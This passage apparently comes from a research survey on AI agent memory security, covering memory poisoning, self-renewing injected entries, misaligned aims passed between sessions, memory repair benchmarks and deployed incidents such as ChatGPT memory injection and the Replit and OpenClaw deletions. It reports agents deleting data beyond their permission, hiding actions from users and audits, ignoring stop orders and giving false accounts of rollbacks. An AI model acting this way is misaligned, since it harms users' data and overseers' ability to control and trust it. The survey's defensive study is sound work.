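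The study's own defence scores the wording of each entry. It cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6% and wrongly rejected none of 326 genuine records, but in a preliminary test it gave little protection against an attacker who knew its rules and reworded the entries. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared how well this defence and others handled reworded forgeries. The last column shows how often the agent could still skip a check that had taken place.

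| Defence | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 99–100% |
| Wording filter | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Detector of unusual entries | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signed entries | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Repeat every check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Execution receipts | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

Signatures did not expose the false records because the hostile plugin is an authorised writer, so its records carry valid signatures. The detector failed because forged and genuine notes looked almost equally ordinary.

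Execution receipts work because they do not rely on the memory's content. Whenever the trusted software that runs the agent's tools completes a check, it adds a receipt to a separate log:

codeᵢ = HMAC(key; actionᵢ, subjectᵢ, stepᵢ, codeᵢ₋₁)

HMAC computes each receipt's authentication code using a secret key. The input includes the previous receipt's code, which chains the receipts together, much as in Schneier and Kelsey's log. When the agent proposes to skip a check, the software verifies the chain and looks for a receipt for the same check on the same subject. If it finds none, it runs the check.

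Rahman and Kim also attacked the receipts directly by trying to forge one without the key, reuse one issued for a different subject, and persuade the agent that the check did not apply. All three attempts failed. The first two succeeded against a simplified version of the check that ignored the subject and the chain, so the check needs both. With 1,000 receipts in the log, the lookup took about 1.5 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time one model call takes.

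*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) uses a similar design to catch models that report tool calls they never made. Its receipts also contain fingerprints of the tool's input and output, so a checker can confirm both that the tool ran and what it returned. The same idea could protect against deletion, though neither study tested this. The memory service could require a receipt from the backup system for the exact notes in question before clearing them on the grounds that a copy exists.

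Receipts protect only the decisions that somebody has connected to them. They also need an expiry date, because a supplier's bank details that passed a check in February may have changed by June. An attacker who obtains the signing key, or can make the trusted software run the genuine check, can produce valid receipts. If the harness may be hostile, the receipts have to come from a system outside it.

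Rahman and Kim argue that the threat grows as models improve, because GPT-4o picked up the hints in reworded notes more reliably than the smaller Llama model did. This is weak evidence about current models, because all three models they tested date from 2024 and the plainly worded attack succeeded every time on each.

### Entries that renew themselves

Poisoned entries usually become less effective as new material displaces them. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested entries that lead the agent back to the attacker's web page, where it picks up the same content and stores it again. This is still a manipulated model, since the attacker controls only the page.

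One group of test agents kept only the most recent text. Ordinary injected instructions disappeared once newer text filled the window, but self-renewing ones lasted through 20 later tasks. Another group searched a store of 3,000 entries. After 300 tasks that exposed them to hostile content, the store held about 240 copies of the attacker's entry, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were hostile. Few real agents would encounter a hostile page 300 times, so the number of copies probably overstates the ordinary risk.

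Expiry rules based on disuse do not help, because an entry that comes up in every session never expires. Deleting one copy does not help either. Blocking the attacker's page would stop the renewal but leave the existing copies in place.

Summarising reduced the attack's success rate from about 77% when the agent kept its raw history to about 12% with one method and between 3% and 15% with another, because it dropped some of the hostile instructions. Yang and colleagues do not accept this as a defence, because even a 15% success rate leaves the agent open to lasting control. Summarising also loses many legitimate facts, such as launch dates. The tests covered two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash.

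### Unwanted aims passed to a later agent

An agent can be compromised without an outside attacker if the model itself has an unwanted aim. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model could pass its aim to an aligned model through a memory store.

Each test has two sessions:

1. A system prompt gives the model an unwanted aim, but the session lacks something the model needs to achieve it, such as a delete tool. The model can write to memory.
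2. A new session starts with a neutral system prompt, an unrelated task and whatever the first session lacked. The memory store is the only link between the two.

A run counts as a success if the first model records the aim and the second carries it out. Each scenario defines the harmful action as a specific tool call, so the researchers can check the final step automatically. The tools are simulated and do no real damage.

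In one of the 20 scenarios, an agent freeing up disk space on a research cluster deletes the only off-site backup, which holds years of data from 43 research groups. Two others also involve destroying data. In one, a coding agent deletes the only copy of a team's wiki, and in the other, a coding agent closes a colleague's parked work in a way that erases it. The rest include leaking news of confidential layoffs, reporting a working drug as a failure and hiding the agent's actions from an audit system.

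The researchers induced the aims with two kinds of prompt. An explicit prompt stated the aim and sometimes suggested carrying it into later sessions. A values-only prompt described what the agent believed and cared about, without telling it to do anything harmful or to write anything down.

| | Explicit aim | Values only |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 58% | 18% |
| Lowest model | 21% (Claude Opus 5) | 4% (Mistral Medium) |
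| Highest model | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

These rates cover ten models. An eleventh, Claude Fable 5, also passed aims on, but its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the scenarios. When the first session had a neutral prompt instead, no model pursued the aim.

The 18% matters most, because those models had to work out both the aim and how to pass it on. But neither figure is an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers ran an automated search for prompts that produced the behaviour, kept the best one for each model and scenario, and arranged the opportunity to act. Das and colleagues note that an aim acquired in training might behave differently from one set by a prompt. The experiment shows that memory can carry an unwanted aim to a sound model, but it does not show how often models will have such aims.

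The aims did not reliably fade over time. In ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the session that stored the aim and the one that tested it. Memory grew substantially in eight combinations, and in five of those the later agent still acted on the aim almost as often as at the start. The other three involved the most harmful actions. In one of them, a later session added a warning that the entry was malicious. In the backup scenario, the entry lost its effect as about 59 kilobytes of other notes accumulated. The sessions in between could add entries but not delete them, so a model that recognised a malicious entry could only add a warning.

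Changing the model between sessions did not reliably help either. In the scenario about a colleague's work, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the deletion in 2 of 8 runs when it had also been the model in the first session, and in 8 of 8 when the memory came from Gemini 3.6 Flash. A team that upgrades its assistant but keeps the old memory store could therefore carry the older model's aims over to the new one.

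### Auditing or disabling the memory

Das and colleagues tested two defences on the same 156 combinations of scenario and model.

| Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| No defence | 71% |
| A second model screens each new entry | 34% |
| No memory tools, but files persist | 11% |

The screening model, Claude Opus 4.8, saw only the text of each entry. It worked better against plainly harmful aims, cutting the attack success rate across all scenarios from 48% to 14%. For aims that were wrong only in context, the rate fell from 68% to 40%.

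Disabling memory cut success by about 85%, but many agents used ordinary files instead. The first model wrote its aim to a file in 74% of sessions. The harness loads memory automatically, but a later agent had to come across the file and open it, so most of these files had no effect. The 11% figure could be too low, since the researchers tuned their prompts for agents with memory tools and did not retune them for files.

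A new file system for each session would also block that route, but a coding agent needs the files from its last session. In response to this finding, Lin and colleagues extended their definition of the memory under test in their November 2026 revision to include files, working summaries and pending plans whenever these carry the information at issue. OpenAI's agents had already used a package registry as a message board in July 2026, although it was not designed as a memory store.

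Provenance offers little help here, because it would correctly show that the agent wrote the entry in an authorised session. Das and colleagues suggest checking whether the current task justifies an action when the agent is about to take it, but they did not test this. Narrower permissions might be enough in some cases. In the wiki scenario, the user asked the second agent to make a commit, which saves changes to the code, and the harness also gave it permission to delete files. If the agent had been able to commit but not delete, it could not have destroyed the wiki with that tool.

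The later agents also attempted the harmful action at the wrong moment, in 32% of runs where the opportunity was absent, compared with 72% where it was present. A harness or memory service that logs refused requests would record many of these attempts. The agent's own account is less useful, because in 53% of the successful runs with an explicit aim, it did not tell the user what it had done.

### Redwood's argument about spreading values

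In 2025, before these measurements, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that long-term memory could turn a rare fault into a common one. The piece describes a hypothetical AI that behaves well almost all the time but occasionally adopts a value its developer would reject. If that value concerns the long-term future, the AI has a reason to influence later instances, and memory gives it a way to do so. Such values would then spread more readily than values that give the AI no such reason.

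Tests before release could miss the fault because it would be rare at that stage, and because testers cannot easily recreate the memories that build up over a long deployment.

This is an argument rather than a measured result. Redwood Research called the risk speculative and said there were no clear examples. The 2026 experiment supports one step of the argument by showing that an aim can pass from one session to the next. It does not show that values arise this way without a prompt, or that they become more common over many sessions. It followed an aim from one writer to one successor and did not measure whether the successor strengthened the entry.

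The proposed countermeasures include resetting the memory periodically, dividing it into independent stores and monitoring the model with a second copy that has no access to the shared memory. The second copy would not inherit the aim stored in that memory, but it might also lack the background to recognise a harmful action. Resetting the memory would not fix a model that was hostile from the start.

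### The same log from two different causes

When an agent misbehaves, its developers have to decide whether to repair the model or the memory store. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the usual evidence suggests repairing the wrong one.

In one experiment, three agents in a reporting system shared a store of company policies. An attacker uploaded one document that looked like a genuine policy and led the agents to include customer numbers or patient identifiers in reports that should have omitted them. Over 20 simulated sessions, the proportion of reports without such identifiers fell to 19% of its starting level by the fifth session and stayed there.

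The paper's theorem states that for every series of session logs from a sound model with a poisoned store, a misaligned model with a clean store could produce an identical series. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the logs of the sound model with the hostile document in its store.
2. Replace the document with harmless text that the search ranks equally highly.
3. Train the model to include the forbidden identifiers as often as before.

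The reports then match, and both sets pass the safety filters. An investigator who sees only this evidence cannot tell the cases apart. If the developers blame the model and retrain it, the document stays in the store and can mislead the new version.

The theorem is narrower than it sounds, because the logs in the proof include the text that each agent retrieved. One set contains the hostile policy and the other contains the replacement, so they are identical only to an investigator who ignores that text or cannot judge it. Ahad and colleagues also claim that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, cannot separate the two cases. It could if the testers emptied the store first, because only the misaligned model would then keep including the identifiers. The paper's own baseline does this, and for the main model, violations were 69 percentage points more frequent with the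 document than without it.

The results of the diagnosis experiment are also more mixed than its headline suggests. The researchers applied three automated methods to 64 failures caused by the document. One method attributed every failure to the model, another attributed half to the model and half to memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. Yet in 59 of 65 cases, the main model's written reasoning cited the hostile document as its authority, so a person reading it would have known to check that document.

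Two reruns can usually separate the causes:

| Test | If the store is at fault | If the model is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, clean store | Fault disappears | Fault remains |
| Trusted model, suspect store | Fault remains | Fault disappears |

Ahad and colleagues developed a version that also finds the responsible entry. It removes one entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task until the fault disappears. It identified the hostile document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios. In the other three, one model kept including patient identifiers after the document was removed. The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios.

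Removing entries one at a time could take 12,000 runs for a memory of 4,000 entries, with three runs per removal. If a single entry is responsible, removing half of the remaining candidates each time would find it in about 12 rounds, or 36 runs. Removing entries one at a time also fails if several entries can each cause the fault, as with the 240 copies in the *Zombie Agents* test.

A rerun can also miss a model that is at fault. A model that acts only when it has the right permission may behave perfectly in a test without that permission, or it may recognise the test. Sometimes both the model and the store need attention. In the experiment on unwanted aims, the second agent would behave well with a clean store, so reruns would correctly identify the entry as the cause. But an earlier model wrote that entry and could write another. The entry's provenance identifies the session and the model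 that the team has to investigate.

### Controls outside the compromised part

A control can keep working after a compromise only if the compromised component cannot disable it. Five kinds of control can meet this condition, but each leaves something unprotected.

External enforcement by the memory service can cap deletions or require a receipt for them, no matter which part of the agent is hostile. It cannot stop harm that falls within the rules, and it needs accurate information about where content came from. Ahad and colleagues blocked 107 of 110 attacks by attaching a permanent "external" label to uploaded documents and stripping instructions from them at retrieval. An existing system that kept such labels for only a single session lost them in 101 of the 110 cases. But even a permanent label can be lost when a document is summarized, and an entry that the agent wrote for its own reasons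 would never have had one.

**Separate credentials** limit what each part of the system can access. The plugin that files meeting notes can have a key that only allows it to add notes. An intruder with that key could add false notes but could not read or erase the client files. The intruder could still abuse anything the plugin is allowed to write, however, and the attack on the medical agent required only false notes.

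Isolation limits how far hostile content spreads. If the billing agent has its own store, a false entry in the project assistant's store cannot reach it directly. Lin and colleagues describe tests by Mudgal and colleagues in which one user's memories leaked to another through a pooled search. Partitioning the store or checking who owned each entry could block the leak. But agents that work together have to exchange information, and a shared file or finished report can carry a hostile instruction. Isolation also removes the benefit of sharing, since the billing agent no longer learns the launch date automatically.

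Logs kept outside the agent's control preserve evidence that it cannot rewrite. They would show that the agent had asked to delete a backup during a routine task, even if it did not tell the user. A reader could not tell from the logs whether the model was deceived or hostile, and they can prevent harm only if a person or program reads them in time to act.

Rebuilding from a trusted state means replacing the compromised component as well as the memory. If a key was stolen, the team has to revoke it before restoring anything, or the intruder can erase the restored copy. If a plugin is hostile, the team has to remove it and every entry it wrote, including those labelled as the agent's own. If the model is at fault, the team needs a different model, a store from before the unwanted entry and a search of any files that both models could reach. Dating the compromise is still difficult, because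 an entry that takes effect only under certain conditions may be months old when it first does harm, so last week's backup may contain it too.

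## Experiments on repairing and restoring memory

The right repair depends on what went wrong. After an adversarial deletion, the team needs to recover the missing entries, usually from the previous day's backup. After benign drift, the team needs to restore the earlier wording of a few entries while keeping the valid updates made since. After an agent is compromised, the team has to find the last state it can trust, which may be months old.

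### One false fact and what came from it

Suppose that on 2 March the project assistant reads a false claim in a supplier's document that the client has waived the security audit, and stores it. On 6 March it writes "Audit waived, launch on track" in its weekly summary. On 9 March it records a lesson that this client doesn't need audits, and on 10 March it emails the audit firm to cancel the booking. Over the same days it stores 40 correct memories, including the name of a new contact. On 12 March somebody notices the mistake.

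The team could repair the store in three ways:

- **Delete the false claim.** This is quick, but the summary and the lesson remain.
- **Restore the copy from 1 March.** This removes all three bad entries and the 40 correct ones.
- **Trace what came from the claim.** The team removes the claim and the lesson, then rewrites the summary from the remaining records. This keeps the correct memories, but it requires a record of what the assistant read when it wrote each entry.

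None of these rebooks the audit.

Some evidence suggests that deleting only the source of the harm is not enough. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues in which an agent built new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all, of it, and that test assumed perfect knowledge of which skills were derived.

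### Removing a bad entry without losing good ones

*MemSecBench* tests whether an agent can clean its own memory. Each of its 310 cases has three stages. In Write, the agent meets hostile content during an ordinary task and may store it. If the agent stores it, the researchers make two copies of the poisoned store. They use one for Execute, which tests whether the entry causes harm in a later task, and the other for Forget, which tests repair, so what the agent does in Execute can't affect the repair.

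The Forget request has the same neutral wording in every case and doesn't identify the bad entry. A repair succeeds only if the hostile content is gone and every required legitimate memory is still there. A judge model compares the memory store before and after the repair, so an agent gets no credit for reporting that it deleted something if it didn't.

Across 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model, agents removed the hostile content in 86.3% of poisoned cases. They kept all the required legitimate memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. So in about 30% of cases, the agent removed the hostile content but lost at least one required memory. An agent that cleans up after an attack can cause the same kind of loss as a deletion attack, so the team should copy the memory store before the cleanup.

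Success depended heavily on the harness. These are the rates of full repair with GPT-5.5 as the model:

| Memory system | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's own files | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0 with linked entities | 86.7% | 35.0% |
| A-MEM | 93.3% | 24.0% |

A-MEM was the best choice under one harness and the worst under the other. Also, a system that is easy to repair isn't necessarily hard to attack. With OpenClaw and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, switching from the harness's own files to A-MEM raised the repair rate from 46.3% to 87.6% but lowered the attack success rate only from 59.0% to 56.5%.

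The researchers ran each case once per combination. The judge model agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of 500 sampled records. A repair that loses one required memory counts as a failure, just like one that loses all of them, so the figures don't show how much a typical failed repair destroys.

Memory systems did much worse in a stricter test of requests to forget something specific. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 135 plain-language requests, such as asking an assistant to forget a home address. They tested six memory systems with three models, and no combination fully satisfied more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%). To satisfy a request, a system had to have stored the fact, which the researchers checked with a second version of each conversation that left out the request. It then had to forget the fact, keep unrelated ones, learn a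 similar new fact and resist attempts to extract the old one. Systems failed by leaving the information extractable or by deleting far more than the user had asked.

### Deleted records that survive in summaries

An agent that reveals a secret after deletion might have guessed it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out with matched controls. One agent sees an invented secret and builds its memory, and then the original record is deleted. An otherwise identical agent goes through the same steps without ever seeing the secret.

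After the deletion, one direct question recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar wording. The controls never produced it. The secret leaked from a summary that the deletion left in place. This summary was the text of the records joined together, so it contained a full copy of the secret by design. The result doesn't show how often a real summary would preserve the secret.

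A second experiment removed that full copy. Each secret had a region, a word and a number, and the agent's memory held the three parts in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the exact secret in 62% to 99% of cases. When the number was missing, they never produced the whole secret but still revealed the other two parts in most cases. Searching a store for the exact text of a deleted secret is therefore a poor test of whether the secret is gone.

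Saleh and colleagues then deleted every summary whose recorded sources included the secret, and rebuilt each one from the other records. Recovery of the secret fell to zero. They describe this as the best case because their benchmark records every source. Provenance records are less complete in practice, as Liu and Zhao's check of cited passages showed.

Scoring errors can also hide a leak. In one test, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero for recovering the secret, but Mistral's replies contained it in 77 of 104 cases and Phi-3's in 78. The scoring program had checked a different field from the one the prompt specified for the answer.

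### Withdrawn records that stay in force

Many systems keep an outdated fact but mark it as invalid, much like a soft delete. This helps with repair only if searches exclude the marked entries. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems do this. They stored a withdrawn policy and its replacement in each system, asked an ordinary question and gave the search results to a model that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

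Graphiti with its default settings and Mem0 with its usual expiry filter switched off both returned the withdrawn policy, even though it was correctly marked as withdrawn, and ranked it first in every scenario. Across nine scenarios and nine models, the agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. They never took it when the search excluded marked records. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because the text it received didn't show which policy was the old one.

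When the researchers described the policy change in ordinary prose, Graphiti marked the old policy in four of nine scenarios, Zep in six, and the other three systems in none. Zep also doesn't pass its marks on to the application, so developers can't filter by them.

In one scenario, the withdrawn policy told the agent to delete all backups if it suspected a breach, while its current instructions prohibited this without written approval from the chief information security officer. The agents still chose to delete the backups in 46.1% of trials, compared with a 4.6% rate of unsafe choices in the other four scenarios with an explicit prohibition. Shen and colleagues can't isolate the cause, since this prohibition had an exception and the old policy also claimed to take precedence. But an agent that reacts this way to an attack would destroy the copies needed to undo it, which is another reason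 to keep backups where the agent can't delete them.

The researchers built a filter that also compares records and withholds the older of two that conflict. It worked wherever marks were available, but on Zep it caught only 4 of 14 withdrawn records. An early version guessed which record was older from its position in the search results. On one store it hid the current policy and kept the withdrawn one, which raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. If the final version can't date the records, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

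### Deleting everything derived from a source

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, designed a store called LinEra that makes a deletion reach every descendant without having to find them. LinEra encrypts each memory, and the key to a derived memory depends on the keys of the memories it came from:

key of a source = F(S, t)

key of a derived memory = HKDF(keys of its parents, F(S, t))

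S is the store's secret state, t is the memory's own tag, F is a function that only someone with S can compute, and HKDF is a standard way of deriving one key from others. To forget a message, the store changes S so that nobody can compute F for that message's tag again. This destroys the message's key and the keys of every summary and lesson that depended on it. Encrypted copies may remain in old backups, but nobody can read them.

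LinEra counts everything in the model's context as a parent of whatever the model writes. Ohrimenko's method does the same for chat replies. The rule is deliberately broad because a model can use a detail from any part of its context. A narrower version that recorded only the three most similar items as parents left the topics of 13 of 71 deleted secrets readable.

Qwen2.5-7B wrote the memories from ten long conversations containing those 71 secrets, such as door codes. It copied 60 of them exactly into derived memories, so surviving copies are a practical problem and not just a product of *AfterDeleteBench*'s design. The researchers then deleted the original messages and gave an attacker every file and all the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had its own independent key, and none with LinEra.

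This also removes many harmless memories. How many depends on how much text the model is given when it writes. The table shows the effect of forgetting a random 1% of conversation turns.

| | Whole-session summaries | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of source turns behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived memories erased | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
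| Answer score after forgetting | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rewriting lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

The score is F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. It covers only questions whose evidence survived, so the whole fall from 27.8 to 13.8 is collateral damage.

If a memory depends on f turns and the user forgets a share p of all turns at random, its chance of survival is

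(1 − p)^f

When p is 1%, a memory based on four turns has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 180 turns has a 16% chance. Whole-session summaries depend on so many turns because the model also read earlier summaries while writing them, so they depend on the sources of those summaries too.

Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving conversation restored the answers in both designs. The session summaries took 19 minutes to rewrite on one graphics processor. The windows took less work because only 57 short passages needed rewriting. Small windows look like the better choice for facts. They are less suitable for general lessons, which Zhang and colleagues found were more reliable when the model drew them from many examples at once. But a lesson drawn from 19 puzzles has at least 19 sources, and erasing any of them would erase the lesson.

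Letting the agent trigger LinEra would also make a deletion attack worse. In an earlier run with a smaller model and whole-session summaries, forgetting one turn erased 58 derived memories on average and 234 at most. No backup could restore them. The agent should therefore be able to hide memories, but a separate service should control permanent erasure.

### Snapshots, dependencies and automatic suspicion

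*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of the whole store at every write. A user can ask in plain language to go back, for example to before a conversation about a trip to Paris. The system searches short descriptions of past changes, picks a version and restores it.

Restoring an earlier version of the memory store worked much better than instructing the model to ignore later events. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score on questions about the earlier state was 36.1 after a restoration and 2.3 with only the instruction. ChronoMem's weak point was choosing which version to restore. On one set of conversations, its first choice was correct 20.5% of the time, and its top five choices included the correct version 38.9% of the time. On a second benchmark, its first choice was correct 33.4% of the time according to the paper's table, or 39.4% according to the paper's text.

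Restoring the wrong version is a serious mistake because ChronoMem cuts off all later versions when it restores an earlier one. Saving the restored state as a new version would preserve them. The team should also confirm the date before restoring anything. Full copies also use a lot of space. With 4,000 one-kilobyte memories and 100 writes a day, the assistant would produce 400 megabytes of uncompressed snapshots a day and fill 10 gigabytes in 25 days. Storing only the changed entries would take far less space.

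Restoring a snapshot works well after a mass deletion, where the log shows when the damage began and little of value has been added since. It is poorly suited to drift because it also undoes every other change made since the snapshot. If "14 March" became "late March" a month ago, it is better to copy that one entry from the old version and leave the rest of the current store alone.

Dependency-guided repair is more selective. Lin and colleagues describe a version by Wang and colleagues that starts from a diagnosed fault, traces its effects through memories and actions, and recomputes only the affected steps. It keeps anything that has independent support. For example, if the client had separately confirmed the launch date, the repair would keep that date when removing the false audit claim. The method improved immediate recovery and made it more efficient, but some faults came back.

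Both approaches need someone to work out what went wrong. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, tried to automate that step with a system called DREAM. It adds a little random noise to each memory's embedding and measures how well the embedding holds up. The idea is that poisoned entries, which attackers shape so that searches will find them, are more fragile than ordinary ones. DREAM then gives suspect entries a lower weight w in searches:

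search score = w × similarity to the query

DREAM doesn't delete anything, so its mistakes can be reversed. Against an attack that plants entries with a hidden trigger phrase, it cut the success rate on a medical-records agent using GPT-5.4 mini from 100% to 2.14%. The agent's accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 71% to 85%. DREAM did less well against MINJA on general-knowledge questions, where 12% of attacks still succeeded. A second model that screened the retrieved memories stopped all of these attacks.

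DREAM assumes that poisoned entries are few and look unusual. It flags any entry that scores more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average. If the scores were normally distributed, it would flag about 21% of the entries in a clean store. Entries regain weight only if they look normal and have proved useful in past tasks, so a correct memory that the agent rarely needs could fade. An attacker who knew about the test could try to write entries that pass it. Liu and colleagues consider such an attacker unlikely, though adaptive attackers have weakened other defences.

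| Method | What it needs | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-store snapshot | The date of the last good state | Mass deletion | Discards valid updates made since |
| Dependency-guided repair | The faulty entry and complete provenance | A known false fact; drift with a known source | Misses effects that nobody recorded |
| DREAM | Few poisoned entries, all unusual | Poisoning that nobody has located | May suppress correct but unusual memories |

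The hard part of using a snapshot to restore a compromised agent is finding the date of the compromise. If a test can detect the fault and the fault persists once it appears, the same binary search used to find a hostile entry can find the first bad copy among 90 nightly ones in about seven tests. DREAM can't restore deleted memories, and it probably wouldn't flag "late March", because that is an ordinary phrase in an ordinary note.

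None of these methods reverses an action outside the store. Su and colleagues exclude such effects from ChronoMem, and Lin and colleagues note that repairing memory does not resolve them, so they need separate handling. The team must still rebook the cancelled audit, and someone who has received a confidential file may have copied it. Provenance can help the team find what to correct. If the action log links the email of 10 March to the memories behind it, the team can list every message that relied on the false claim. The log of sent messages must not roll back with the memory, or the assistant might send some of them again.

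### Keeping history and erasing on request

A team that keeps old versions of an agent's memory for 90 days can undo a deletion attack discovered late, but those versions can still contain a phone number that a client has asked the team to erase. LinEra makes old copies of the number unreadable, but anyone who could issue false erasure orders could use the same method to make the whole history unreadable.

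If the service keeps a separate record of genuine erasure orders, the assistant's own deletions stay recoverable. A person or another system still has to verify each order before the service destroys the keys. The service could hide the data immediately but wait three days to destroy the keys, leaving time to stop a flood of false orders sent over a weekend. European data protection law requires erasure "without undue delay", so whether a team may wait at all is a legal question.

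A rollback must then respect every erasure made since the copy. Suppose that the assistant stores the client's number on Monday and includes it in a summary on Tuesday. The client requests erasure on Wednesday, and on Thursday the supplier's PDF causes a mass deletion. The team would restore the store in this order:

1. Stop the cause, by removing the PDF and the assistant's permission to delete.
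2. Restore Tuesday night's copy somewhere the assistant can't read it.
3. Apply Wednesday's erasure to the number and to the summary that contains it, then rewrite the summary from the remaining records.
4. Reapply any permissions or policies that changed after Tuesday night, so that a withdrawn policy does not come back into force.
5. Add the valid memories from Wednesday and Thursday, if they survive in a log.
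6. Ask for the number in several ways and read the full replies before reconnecting the assistant.

The rollback condition in Verifiable Memory Governance requires the third and fourth steps. Both depend on the record of erasures, which must also list permission changes and must not roll back with the store. The record can identify entries by their tags, so it needn't contain the number itself.

With LinEra, the keys need different treatment from the data. The team can restore Tuesday's encrypted memories, but it has to use the current secret state with them, because Tuesday's would make the number readable again. It must destroy old copies of the secret state and protect the current one, since losing that would make the whole store unreadable. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the current state in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys.

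Routine maintenance can also destroy the history. The secret state grows by about one kilobyte with each erasure, so LinEra can occasionally replace it with a fresh one and re-encrypt the readable memories. Backups made under the old state then become unreadable, even if they contain nothing anyone asked to erase. To prevent this, the team would have to re-encrypt every recovery point still inside the retention window before replacing the state.

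## Reported deletions and compromises in deployed systems

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a simple prompt injection, much like the one in the hypothetical supplier's PDF, could make ChatGPT delete every memory it had saved about a user. Since then, agents have destroyed or tried to destroy databases, emails and cloud resources, but the best-documented cases did not involve agent memory.

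### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

ChatGPT saved memories through a tool called bio, and OpenAI's software added them to later conversations. Rehberger tried three ways of giving the model hostile text in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Instructions in a Google document and in an uploaded image both led ChatGPT to save false memories. A web page did not work at first, but he sometimes succeeded by having ChatGPT create an image and then save a memory. He concluded that OpenAI was probably relying on a model to recognise hostile text, because nothing blocked the memory tool after ChatGPT had read a web page.

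Rehberger could plant dozens of memories at once. He mentioned deletion only briefly and did not report how many attempts he made.

*Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a second post from Embrace The Red, describes planting a memory that the user liked to have every question answered with a maintenance notice. ChatGPT then refused every request, even in new conversations, until the user found and removed the entry. The user's other memories were intact but unusable in the meantime. An attacker can therefore make a memory store unavailable without deleting anything, so a cap on deletions would not prevent this attack. It is easier to repair than a mass deletion, because the user only has to remove one bad entry, whereas restoring an empty store requires a backup.

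Both attacks fit the manipulated-model threat. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed because outsiders could change stored data that affected all of a user's later conversations. The classification could affect the remedy, since developers might address a model safety problem by training the model to resist such attacks, but a security vulnerability by restricting what the memory tool can do.

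Embrace The Red recommended such restrictions:

- Do not run tools automatically once untrusted content has entered the conversation.
- If a tool must run, show the user what it will do and let them decide.
- Always ask the user before a dangerous operation, such as deleting all memories.
- Limit how many memories one action can add.

Rehberger also advised users to check their stored memories regularly.

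Companies have since treated similar findings as security problems. AWS's security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) covers Rehberger's later attacks on two of Amazon's coding assistants and notes that some commands could run without human confirmation. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code's memory that Cisco disclosed and that a fix now blocks. Microsoft (2026) reported that several behaviours researchers had found could no longer be reproduced, and that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now lists memory poisoning.

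The underlying weakness remains. Rehberger planted false memories in Google's Gemini in 2025, and Pulipaka and colleagues did so in ChatGPT and Claude in 2026. Neither report tests whether the earlier deletion of ChatGPT's memories would still work.

### Deletions without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, which was supposed to prevent changes, but the agent still had permission to change the database. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked after seeing empty query results. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it after the event.

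The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's guide already described a rollback covering both database changes and the agent's conversation context. This kind of rollback also removes the agent's record of what it did, so a team that uses it needs a separate log. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode for the agent.

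In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was much larger, so OpenClaw had to summarise the conversation to fit its context window. In messages reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue said that the instruction to wait was lost in the summary. She told the agent three times in three minutes to stop, but it kept deleting emails until she shut it down on the computer that was running it.

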